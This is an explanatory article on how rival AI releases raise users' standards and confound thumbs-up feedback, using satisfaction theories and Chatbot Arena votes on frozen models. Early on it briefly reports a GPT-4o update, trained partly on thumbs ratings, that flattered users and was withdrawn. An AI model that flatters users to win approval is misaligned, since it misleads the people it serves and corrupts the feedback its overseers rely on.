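# How rival and earlier AI models distort thumbs-up feedback, and what that does to training

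## What a thumbs-up records and why the user's alternatives matter

Many AI assistants let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies use the clicks to monitor their models, decide which new version to launch, and train models. A click records the user's judgment of an answer, which depends partly on what the user has come to expect. Suppose a user spends a morning with a rival company's new model, which finds the fault in a broken spreadsheet formula on the first attempt. That afternoon, the user asks their usual assistant about a similar formula and gets a sound answer after one wrong guess. A month earlier, the user would have accepted this and perhaps even clicked thumbs-up. Now the user clicks thumbs-down, although the assistant hasn't changed, and the company sees only that the user was dissatisfied.

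Economists call a person's best available alternative an outside option. For the user of an AI assistant, this is usually a rival's model, though a model the provider has since replaced can serve as a similar comparison. Outside options in AI improve every few months, and a thumbs rating doesn't record what they were.

### What the buttons collect

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 let users send feedback, most commonly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and often with a request for details. Almost all of these products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback, or they asked for it in less depth. When the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, some thought the thumbs referred to the text just generated, while others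 thought they referred to the whole feature. This ambiguity matters because someone rating the whole product is already close to comparing it with other products.

Two figures summarise a batch of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The thumbs-up share is the fraction of ratings that are thumbs-up. The rating rate is the fraction of answers that receive any rating. If users rate 60 of 10,000 answers and 45 of those ratings are thumbs-up, the thumbs-up share is 75% and the rating rate is 0.6%.

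A rating rate of 0.6% is realistic. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks in the spring of 2025. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. The researchers attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Rates differ a good deal between products, but in all three described here a small minority of answers has to represent the rest. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that on a public Meta chatbot in 2022, 2.6% of the bot's messages drew a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down, for a rating rate of 4.8% and a thumbs-up share of only 54%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts heart reactions, a similar one-tap signal, at about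 0.1% of messages in Meta's assistant.

### From ratings to a new model

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes all three uses of thumbs ratings in a single product.

After the update had reached all users, OpenAI's staff spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. This kind of monitoring compares one period with another, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed between them.

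Thumbs help OpenAI decide whether to release a new model. The company first runs the candidate through automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by its own experts. It then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or the new version over the same days. The company compares the groups' thumbs, usage patterns, and choices between two answers shown side by side. A side-by-side choice is a relative verdict, because the user only has to say which answer is better. A thumb on a single answer is an absolute verdict on whether that answer is good enough, and the user has to supply the standard.

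The remaining use of thumbs feedback is training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, describes thumbs as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models to apply its behaviour guidelines. Two mechanisms explain how a click can change a model.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers commonly build it from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that outputs the score, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They then adjust the network until its scores agree with human judgments. If the judgments are choices between pairs of answers, the preferred answer should get the higher score. If they are thumbs, the network learns to predict how likely an answer is to receive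 a thumbs-up. Developers train a reward model so that they can score millions of answers that no person will read.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each gets a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. Developers combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published guidelines and whether users like the answer, and notes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It added thumbs as another signal in the GPT-4o update. Some developers use thumbs less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's character chatbots, describes training a model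 to predict thumbs-up. The developers used that model's scores to help select good answers as training examples, but not in reinforcement learning.

### Quality, standard and the odds of a thumbs-up

Let q be the quality of an answer as the user perceives it, and let r be the user's standard, the lowest quality the user will accept. Both symbols come from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which found that visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena judged unchanged models more harshly over time. In the paper's model, a voter who sees two answers rejects both when the better one falls short of r.

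For a single answer, a strict cut-off at r would be too rigid, because the same person can judge similar answers differently on different days. A smoother rule lets the chance of approval rise gradually as q pulls ahead of r. If p is the probability that the user's verdict is favourable, then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = q − r

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of disapproval. When q equals r, the log-odds are zero and the probability of approval is 50%, rising to 73% when q exceeds r by 1.

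The problem arises because the formula depends only on the difference between q and r. In the table, we start from an assistant with q = 2 and users with r = 1, and assume for now that pleased and displeased users are equally likely to click.

| Situation | q | r | q − r | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| A rival's release raises the standard | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
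| A faulty update lowers quality | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A good update coincides with a rival's release | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 73% |

A rise of 0.5 in the standard and a fall of 0.5 in quality produce the same 11-point drop. More data of the same kind would not separate them, since even a million ratings would only make the 62% estimate more precise. The bottom row is an equal problem for the provider, because its engineers have made a real improvement and the thumbs-up share has not changed.

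When one user compares answers a and b side by side, the user's standard, r, cancels out of the difference between them: (q_a − r) − (q_b − r) = q_a − q_b. But r still affects a thumb on a single answer. It also affects the scores of a reward model trained on thumbs, because the model's inputs include the conversation and the answer but not the user's alternatives.

In Chen and colleagues' account, perceived quality, q, depends on the answer, the task and how closely the person looks. Someone who has watched a rival's model catch an error may start to check for that sort of error everywhere. The old assistant's q then falls even though its text is the same. Chen and colleagues count both this closer scrutiny and a higher threshold as a rising standard, because both are changes in the judge. Either could explain the thumbs-down from the user with the spreadsheet, and it would look the same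 in both cases.

### Three routes from a rival's release to the ratings

The formula describes a user's judgment, but most judgments never reach the company. The company gets a rating only if the user still uses the product, asks it something, and then clicks. A rival's release can therefore affect the data in three ways. It can shift the standards of users who keep rating, change who uses the product and what they ask, and change which users bother to rate.

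All three are sources of confounding. Confounding occurs when another factor influences both a supposed cause and the measured outcome, making the two appear related in a misleading way. Suppose a company wants to know whether its June update improved its assistant. A competitor's strong release in May may have led the company to hurry the update out and also made users harder to please in June. Comparing April's ratings with June's would then make the update seem responsible for a fall that the competitor caused. The comparison would be misleading in the same way even if the timing of the update were a coincidence.

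In the spreadsheet example and the second row of the table, the rival lowers the thumbs-up share by raising raters' standards. This can show up in a company's figures even if only some raters are affected. If one rater in five has tried the rival and now holds a standard of 1.5, while the rest remain at 1, the thumbs-up share falls from 73% to about 71%. The company could easily mistake that drop for a minor fault in its latest version.

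The share of ratings that are thumbs-up can change when users leave or ask different questions, even if nobody's opinion of the answers changes. Suppose that 1,000 ratings a week come from programmers, who approve 60% of the time, and 1,000 from people who want help with writing, who approve 85% of the time. The overall share is 72.5%. A competitor then releases a better coding model, and half of the programmers' requests go there. With 500 coding ratings and 1,000 writing ratings left, the share rises to 76.7%, even though the company has lost business to a stronger rival. The same thing happens if the programmers stay as customers but take only their coding elsewhere. Approval also differs by task in real products. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could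 score well by recognising the type of request instead of judging the answer.

The decision to click is a filter of its own. Let c₊ be the chance that a pleased user clicks and c₋ the chance that a displeased one does. The odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings that arrive are then p × c₊ divided by (1 − p) × c₋, which gives

observed log-odds = q − r + ln( c₊ / c₋ )

If both groups are equally ready to click, the extra term is zero and the ratings reflect the verdicts. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 answers please their readers and 3,000 do not, and that 1% of each group clicks. The company receives 70 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Then a rival releases a model, and dissatisfied users click twice as often because they now know that better answers exist. Thumbs-down rise to 60, and the thumbs-up share falls from 70% to 54%, although nobody's opinion of the answers has changed. The overall rating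 rate hints at the shift by rising from 1% to 1.3%, but it can also stay the same if one group clicks more and the other clicks less.

Whether users click thumbs-up probably depends on more than the quality of the answer. On Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues observed that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question early in a conversation but reacted to the concrete answer at the end, and that thumbs-up tended to cluster around the goodbyes. Page design matters too. Frik and colleagues found that the buttons are harder to discover when they appear only after the user hovers over an answer, so a redesign could change the mix of raters in the same week as a competitor's launch.

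A rising thumbs-up share is not evidence that users' standards stayed the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with AI can undermine people's judgment, tabulates monthly thumbs feedback for Anthropic's assistant Claude. The thumbs-up share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, an increase of about 0.65 in log-odds. If the user population, their questions and their clicking habits were fixed, q − r grew by 0.65. Answers might have improved by that amount while standards stayed the same, or by 1.65 while standards rose by 1.

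The people giving ratings, and the kinds of conversations they rate, may also have changed over the period. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who give ratings are a self-selected group, though they still consider trends within the data informative. They also found that software development, the largest category, made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of questions. Each monthly sample contains about 42,857 ratings, except for the final, partial month, so the sample sizes can't show whether users became more or less likely to rate a conversation, which could have hinted at a change in who was rating.

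## How people set the standard they rate against

A provider that wants to predict how much a rival's release will lower its ratings needs to know how users set r, the lowest quality they will accept. Marketing researchers and psychologists studied this question before people rated chatbots, and they disagree. Some theories imply that a competitor's product can't raise r, others that it raises r almost immediately, and others that it does so only after weeks of use.

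### Expectations about the product itself

Much of the marketing research on satisfaction starts from expectation-disconfirmation theory. In this theory, a person forms an expectation of how well a product will perform before using it, and afterwards compares its performance with that expectation. The gap, called disconfirmation, is positive if the product did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, treated satisfaction as the result of both expectation and disconfirmation, and tested this in a two-stage field study of a flu vaccination. The results supported the model for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

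If E is the expectation and P the performance as the person perceives it, a simple version of the model is

satisfaction = aE + b(P − E)

A higher expectation lowers satisfaction through the gap, but it also raises satisfaction through the term aE, because people tend to experience what they expect. Psychologists call this effect assimilation. With a = 0.3 and b = 1, a one-point rise in the expectation lowers satisfaction by 0.7 points.

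Researchers disagree about how large *a* is. In *The Antecedents and Consequences of Customer Satisfaction for Firms*, Anderson and Sullivan (1993) analysed a representative survey of 22,300 customers of major products and services in Sweden. To their surprise, they found that expectations had no direct effect on satisfaction, which depended on perceived quality and on the gap between that quality and expectations. *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019) pooled the results of many studies and found that ratings do move towards expectations.

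Quality seems to affect ratings directly, as well as through its gap from the standard. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* reports a laboratory experiment that agrees with the Swedish survey on this. If the same holds for AI answers, a fall in quality should lower ratings somewhat more than an equal rise in the standard, whereas the log-odds formula treats the two as equivalent.

Anderson and Sullivan also found that quality below expectations affects satisfaction more than quality above them. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortfall counts double and that a rival's release raises every user's standard by 1. For an assistant with q = 2, users whose standard was 1.5 go from a surplus of 0.5 to a shortfall of 0.5, which counts as 1. Their chance of approving an answer falls from 62% to 27%. Without the extra weight on shortfalls, it would fall to 38%. Users whose standard was 0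 still have a surplus after the release, and their chance of approval falls only from 88% to 73%. A rival's release should therefore lower ratings most for a product that was only just good enough.

The damage should also vary by task. In the Swedish data, a gap between quality and expectations was more likely when customers could easily evaluate quality. A user can see within seconds whether a spreadsheet formula works, but may never find out whether career advice was good. If AI users resemble the Swedish customers, the fall should be larger on coding and spreadsheet questions than on open-ended advice.

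All of this assumes that the rival's release raises E, but the theory gives little reason to think it does. According to *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman, 1993), the dominant view in this research is that an expectation is a customer's prediction of what will happen in the next transaction. Someone who has just watched a rival's model solve a hard problem has no reason to predict that their usual assistant will now do better, and may even predict that it will do worse. On a strict reading, the thumbs-up share of an unchanged assistant should stay the same unless users assume that all assistants have improved together.

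### Standards drawn from other brands

In *Modeling Consumer Satisfaction Processes Using Experience-Based Norms* (1983), Woodruff, Cadotte and Jenkins proposed that people compare a brand with a norm built from their experience, which can include other brands. The norm is what they think a product of this type should be able to do, so it can rise even if they don't expect more from their own brand.

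The same researchers, Cadotte, Woodruff and Jenkins (1987), then tested which standards people use in *Expectations and Norms in Models of Consumer Satisfaction*. They compared three: the performance people expected of the brand, the typical performance of the product type (the product norm) and the performance of the best brand (the best-brand norm). They questioned people before and after use, in three use situations, and compared how well models built on each standard fitted the answers. The results supported the general idea of disconfirmation and suggested that people use both norms in addition to their expectations of the brand.

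How much a new release changes a user's standard depends on which norm the user applies. Suppose a user has tried three assistants with typical qualities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and mostly uses the middle one. The product norm, taken as the average, is 1.5, and the best-brand norm is 2.0. If the leading company releases a model of quality 3.0, the best-brand norm rises by a full point, but the average rises only to 1.83. If the weakest assistant improves from 1.0 to 1.9 instead, the average rises to 1.8 and the best-brand norm doesn't change. Users who compare with the best brand would therefore react strongly to a better leading model and not at all to an improvement in the weakest one, while users who compare with the average would react mildly to both.

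The 1983 paper added a zone of indifference, a band around the norm within which a person feels neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Users presumably don't rate answers that fall inside this band. If so, a moderate rise in the norm would leave some answers that used to get a thumbs-up with no rating, and only a larger rise would turn them into thumbs-down. A provider that watches only for a surge of thumbs-down could miss the start of the change, when the number of thumbs-up and the share of answers rated would both fall.

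According to Zeithaml and colleagues, there was still no consensus by 1993 on which standard people use or how many they use at once. How much weight people give other brands probably depends on how many they know. *Focal Brand Experience and Product-Based Norms as Moderators* followed customers of a professional service for businesses over time and found that some of the links leading to satisfaction held for everyone, while others varied with the type and extent of a customer's experience. A rival's new model may therefore change the ratings of users who try several assistants but not those of loyal users.

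### Satisfaction and the decision to leave

A better rival model gives users a reason to leave as well as something to compare with. In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people use one standard to judge whether they are satisfied and another to decide whether to stay. Griffin explains both in *Social Exchange Theory*, a textbook chapter on their work. The comparison level, which determines satisfaction, is the threshold above which an outcome seems attractive. The comparison level for alternatives is the worst outcome a person will accept and still stay, and it depends on the best option available elsewhere. Someone whose comparison level for clerical work is $8 an hour is satisfied with $9 and feels exploited at $7. If another employer offers $10, the person earning $9 may leave a job they were happy with.

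For AI assistants, the comparison level plays the part of r, and the outside option sets the comparison level for alternatives. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, wrote the distinction as a pair of equations:

satisfaction = O − CL

commitment = O + I − A

Here O is the value of the present relationship, CL the comparison level, A the value of the best alternative, and I the investments a person would lose by leaving, such as time or shared possessions. A doesn't appear in the equation for satisfaction. CL doesn't appear in the equation for commitment because the person applies it to both the relationship and the alternative, so it cancels, just as r does when a user compares two answers side by side.

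Rusbult tested the equations with 171 students, who read a story and imagined themselves as its main character. The character's partner had moved away, and someone else was now interested in dating the character. This newcomer was moderately attractive in some versions and moderately unattractive in others. The students' commitment to the existing relationship averaged about 18.7 out of 27 when the newcomer was unattractive and 16.5 when the newcomer was attractive. Their satisfaction with the relationship did not change significantly. It did fall when the partner had moved 1,000 miles away instead of 60, so the questions could detect a change in satisfaction. In a survey of 111 students about their own relationships, the quality of their alternatives likewise helped predict commitment but did not significantly improve the prediction of satisfaction.

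For AI, this result means a rival could take a provider's users without first lowering the provider's ratings. Suppose an assistant is worth 6 to a user whose comparison level is 5, so the user is satisfied and clicks thumbs-up. If the user then learns of a rival worth 8 and has little to lose by switching, they leave, and their last ratings are as good as their earlier ones. The reverse can happen at work. An employee who uses a stronger assistant at home may come to expect a 7, but the employer allows only the assistant worth 6. The employee keeps using it and clicking thumbs-down. Providers can use data on departing subscribers to measure how common the first pattern is, but not the second, because the dissatisfied employee remains a user.

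The second pattern is more likely when users have invested in an assistant, because switching would mean losing or rebuilding their saved conversations, custom instructions and familiarity with how it behaves. *How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction*, a meta-analysis covering more than 133,000 customers, found that satisfaction was less closely related to repurchase when customers faced high procedural costs, such as the effort of learning a new system, or high relational costs, such as losing a valued personal connection. When such costs are high, a provider can keep a growing number of dissatisfied users, all of whom can rate its answers.

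Rusbult's experiment shows that people can know about a better alternative without becoming less satisfied. It doesn't show what happens once they have experienced that alternative, because the character in the story had not yet dated the newcomer. In Thibaut and Kelley's theory, past experience and the outcomes of similar people both help form the comparison level. Trying a rival's assistant takes a few minutes and doesn't require giving up the old one. A rival that was only an alternative can therefore become part of the user's comparison level in an afternoon, and from then on it affects both standards.

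There is less evidence on the comparison level itself. Schaefer and Kornienko, in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, note that research on exchange has focused almost exclusively on alternatives. Rusbult did not try to measure the comparison level, arguing that most people can't separate what a relationship is like from what they expect of relationships in general. Users asked to report q and r separately would probably have the same difficulty.

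### The average and range of past experience

In Thibaut and Kelley's theory, experience with a rival can raise the comparison level, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Two theories from the psychology of judgment are precise enough to use in calculations.

According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge a thing against a neutral point, the adaptation level, that combines their past experiences of similar things. In Helson's experiments, people called the same weights lighter when they also lifted a much heavier one. In the simplest version of the theory, the adaptation level is the average of those past experiences, and the judgment is proportional to the difference between the thing and that average.

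An average built from many experiences moves slowly. If a user has seen 100 answers with an average quality of 5, one answer of quality 9 from a rival raises the average only to 5.04. Fifty such answers raise it to 6.33. Chen and colleagues predicted from this that people should judge an unchanged model more harshly as the months pass, but not noticeably more harshly right after using a strong one. Their votes on frozen models can test both parts of the prediction.

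Allen Parducci objected that an average leaves out too much. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so adaptation-level theory implies that a person's total satisfaction can't depend on how good and bad experiences are distributed. Parducci found that it does, even when the average is the same. His range-frequency theory says that a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank:

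J = wR + (1 − w)F

The range value, R, is the item's distance from the worst item divided by the distance from worst to best. The frequency value, F, is the fraction of the other items that rank below it. The weight w is about 0.5 in experiments, according to *Theories of Contextual Judgement*.

Suppose a user remembers five answers, with qualities of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and rates the one with quality 6. The user then tries a rival model, sees answers of quality 9 and 10, and goes back to the same answer.

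| | Before the rival | After the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Range value, R | (6 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.80 | (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.50 |
| Frequency value, F | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 3 / 6 = 0.50 |
| Rating, J, with w = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| Adaptation level (average) | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Distance above the adaptation level | 1.6 | 0.1 |

If this user clicks thumbs-up for any rating above 0.6, the same answer now gets a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. Adaptation-level theory also predicts a lower rating, because the answer was well above average and is now barely above it.

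The theories differ on how quickly ratings change. Suppose a user remembers 100 answers, again ranging from 2 to 7 with an average of 4.4, and then sees one answer of quality 12. The average rises by less than 0.1, but the range doubles. The range value of an answer with quality 6 therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and its rating falls by about 0.2. Under range-frequency theory, then, one outstanding answer from a rival can lower ratings immediately, provided the user still has it in mind when rating. Ratings can also decline more slowly through rank, as the user sees more answers slightly better than the old assistant's, even if none of them sets a new record.

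Experiments support Parducci's view that rank is important. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere compared six theories of how context affects judgment by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary while varying what others doing the same work earned. They describe substantial earlier evidence that rank matters in many kinds of judgment, much of it from experiments that varied how often items appeared independently of their average. It remains uncertain which answers AI users have in mind when they rate a response. Participants in these experiments see the whole set of salaries or weights, but a user's memory of past answers is patchy and probably favours recent and remarkable ones.

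People in such studies may instead feel the same as before but use the words of the scale differently. A person who has tried a better assistant may enjoy the old one's answer as much as ever but no longer think it deserves a thumbs-up. Whether the person's enjoyment or use of the scale has changed matters to anyone who studies happiness, but it matters less to a provider, which receives a thumbs-down either way.

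### Movers between cheap and expensive cities

Laboratory studies can show that context shifts judgment, but they rarely last long enough to show whether people carry a standard from one setting into another. Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein (2006) studied this by following 928 households that had moved between American cities and comparing the rents they paid. To a family used to San Francisco rents, for example, rents in Pittsburgh seem low. Families from expensive cities rented more expensive homes than similar families from cheap ones. When they later moved again within the new city, they adjusted their spending and ended up close to comparable locals.

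The later adjustment counts against the possibility that movers from expensive cities were richer or fonder of large homes in ways the data did not record, because wealth and taste should still have affected their next choice of home. *Memory and Reference Prices* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2019) explains both halves of the finding through memory. On seeing rents in the new city, the mover recalls normal rents in the old one, and the contrast makes the new rents seem surprisingly low or high. As the mover sees more local rents, the mover comes to remember those as normal, and the surprise fades.

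The study measured spending, not satisfaction, so it supports the idea that people bring their old standard to a new setting more than it supports any particular forecast about thumbs ratings. If ratings work in a similar way, a user who tries a rival for a week and then returns to the old assistant for good should rate it harshly at first and more leniently over time. But few AI users make a lasting move, as a family leaving San Francisco does. Many use several competing assistants during the same period (multi-homing), and each use of the stronger one refreshes their memory of it, so their higher standard may never fade. A provider could test for this difference by comparing users who return from a rival for good with users who keep switching, if it could tell them apart.

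### Satisfaction ranked against competitors

Some marketing researchers concluded that companies should stop relying on absolute satisfaction scores and ask how a brand ranks among the brands a customer uses. The best-known proposal is the Wallet Allocation Rule, which Timothy Keiningham and colleagues published in 2011. It estimates a brand's share of wallet, the fraction of a customer's spending in a category that goes to that brand, from the brand's satisfaction rank and the number of brands, n, that the customer uses:

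share of wallet = (1 − rank / (n + 1)) × 2 / n

Keiningham and colleagues reported that the rule tracked customers' spending much better than absolute satisfaction did. Suppose a user pays for two assistants and rates the provider's at 8 out of 10 and a rival's at 7. The rule predicts that the provider, ranked first, gets 67% of the user's spending. If the rival puts out a new release that the user rates at 9, the provider falls to second and its predicted share falls to 33%, even though its own score is still 8. Thumbs ratings would not show this drop, because they resemble the absolute score.

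The rule uses only the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them, so a provider that scores 8 against a rival's 9 gets the same estimate as one that scores 2. The average share across the n brands a customer uses is also always 1/n. Customers who use fewer brands therefore give each a larger share on average, whatever they think of them, so part of the rule's success comes from counting brands rather than measuring satisfaction. A good fit also doesn't establish that rank drives use, since people may rank a brand first because they use it most. Applying the rule to AI assistants raises another problem, because a flat monthly subscription doesn't change with use, and a user can move most of their questions to a rival while spending the same amount.

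### Predictions for thumbs ratings

The accounts lead to different forecasts for an assistant that stays the same while a rival releases a stronger model. The table gives each account's forecast for users who stay and keep rating. "Personal use" means the user has to try the rival, not just hear about it.

| Account | Direction of the thumbs-up share | Speed | Does it need personal use of the rival? |
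|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-disconfirmation | No change, unless users come to expect more of their own assistant; then down, most of all if it was only just good enough | As fast as expectations change | No, news or advertising could be enough |
| Best-brand norm | Down if the rival becomes the best the user knows; otherwise no change | Fast, once the user recognises a new leader | Usually, since the norm comes from experience |
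| Product norm | Down, but by less | Gradual | Usually, since the norm comes from experience |
| Comparison level and comparison level for alternatives | No change while the rival is only an alternative; down once it raises the comparison level | Leaving can come at once; lower ratings follow experience | Not for leaving; for ratings, the experience of similar people may also count |
| Adaptation level | Down | Slow, over many encounters; may fade if the user stops using the rival | Yes, or repeated exposure to its answers |
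| Range-frequency | Down | A possible drop after one outstanding answer, then a slower decline through rank | Yes, or exposure to its answers |
| Relative satisfaction | Possibly no change, even as the provider's rank falls | Rank changes as soon as the user prefers the rival | Yes, since the user has to rate both |

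## Evidence that people judge unchanged models more harshly over time

Under most of these accounts, a rival's progress can lower the ratings of an unchanged assistant. Researchers can rarely test this with data from inside a product, because the model, its users and their questions all change over time. Chen and colleagues found a better source in the public voting records of Chatbot Arena, where people judged unchanged models for more than a year without knowing which models they were.

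### Blind votes on frozen models

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe a site where a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers asked for comparisons because they thought it would be hard to get so many people to apply one grading scale.

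Voters who click "both are bad" still give an absolute verdict. LMArena, the site's later operator, describes the button as an option for responses that aren't "up to your standards", which is close to asking voters about r directly. Arena collects both absolute and relative verdicts from the same crowd, on the same models, over the same months.

Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of frozen models. They counted a model as frozen if its vendor published it as a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4-0613, or its developer released its weights as a single file, such as llama-2-70b-chat. They excluded 23 names, including gemini-pro, that could start pointing to a newer model without notice. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

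They also had to compare each pair with itself, because better models kept joining the site. Suppose voters reject both answers from an old pair 20% of the time in January and 30% in June. By June, half of the votes go to a new, stronger pair, which voters reject only 10% of the time. The overall share is 20% in both months, although people have become much harsher on the old pair. The study's main equation avoids this problem:

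chance of "both are bad" = α + β × (months since May 2023)

Each pair has its own α, which accounts for how good its two models are. The slope β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same two models change over time.

### The size of the rise

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. On average, voters chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of votes. The standard error allows for news or site changes that affect every vote in a given week, and would otherwise have been a misleadingly small 0.07.

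Few pairs lasted for the whole period, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the slope comes from many short, overlapping stretches. Fourteen pairs allow a simpler comparison because each received at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen, and the overall rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. On average, the later votes came about five months after the earlier ones. The fourteen included some of the strongest pairs of 2023 as well as pairs of small open models.

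The direction of the drift is clearer than its speed. Among pairs that voters judged for at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Separate estimates for each calendar month put August 2024 at 17.8 points above May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Based on the main slope, Chen and colleagues tell providers to expect about 21 points a year, but these two lower estimates imply 13 or 14.

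For the fourteen pairs, the rise is about 0.5 in log-odds, as large as the hypothetical rise in r that took the thumbs-up share from 73% to 62%. The two aren't quite comparable, because a thumbs-down requires one answer to fall short and "both are bad" requires two. If two equally good models always disappointed on the same prompts, each model's failure rate would also have risen from 15.5% to 23.3%. If their failures were independent, it would have risen from 39% to 48%. Under either assumption, an unchanged assistant would lose 8 or 9 points of approval in about five months, not counting any change in which users click.

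### Rejections rose while the ranking held

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties stayed about the same. Among the remaining votes for a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). That share could have moved by at most about 1.9 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, their choices would have drifted towards 50–50.

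The relative verdicts were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when the site had few votes and a small set of early models, and then settled at 4 to 6 points below its starting level. Stability isn't guaranteed in theory either. When voters raise their standards, they reject some pairs of mediocre answers they would once have chosen between, and their remaining choices could favour the stronger model more or less than before. The stability seen in 2024 therefore may not hold for other voters or models.

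A leaderboard built on relative verdicts can't show this kind of shift. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that only the differences between models' scores carry information, so the site fixes one old model at 1114 points and places the others around it. If everyone became stricter with every model, no score would have to change, but a provider tracking only how often its model's answers are accepted would see a decline. Of the eighteen frozen models with enough votes to check, seventeen were rejected significantly more often in their own pairs over time, and their providers could have concluded that all seventeen had deteriorated. Because the models share the drift, frozen reference models can help correct for it.

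Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards seem to have risen along with the models' quality, so the overall rejection rate barely changed.

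Model quality has since risen faster than people's standards. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), an AI Engineer conference talk, Peter Gostev of Arena reports that rejection rates for battles among the top 25 models fell from roughly 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to about 12% after OpenAI's o1 and then to about 9%. These aren't frozen pairs, so the fall could equally mean that standards stopped rising or that they kept rising, but more slowly than the models improved. Gostev thinks people's expectations have continued to shift, but the frozen-pair evidence ends in August 2024, so whether the drift continued at the same pace is unknown.

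### Prompts, serving and the website

Even if judges had not become harsher, the same models could have looked worse if people asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently, or the voting page changed. The table shows the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes when Chen and colleagues adjusted for each possibility or restricted the data.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise per month (points) | Standard error |
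|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with one turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Frequently recurring prompts | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
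| Within periods between any page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Without the last week's surge in traffic | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Harder prompts are the most difficult of these explanations to rule out. The public log includes labels for each prompt, such as whether it involves code or requires specialist knowledge, but not its text. A language model assigned the difficulty labels using the same criteria throughout, so their meaning didn't change, but two coding questions with identical labels can still differ greatly in difficulty.

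The researchers therefore calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter to explain the whole trend. Under a conventional assumption, they would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded features. That figure depends heavily on the assumption. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, and if a complete description of the prompts could explain 10%, the ratio would fall to 2.7. Votes on identical prompts would settle the question, but the nearest available subset, prompts that recur often, is too small to rule out a rise of zero.

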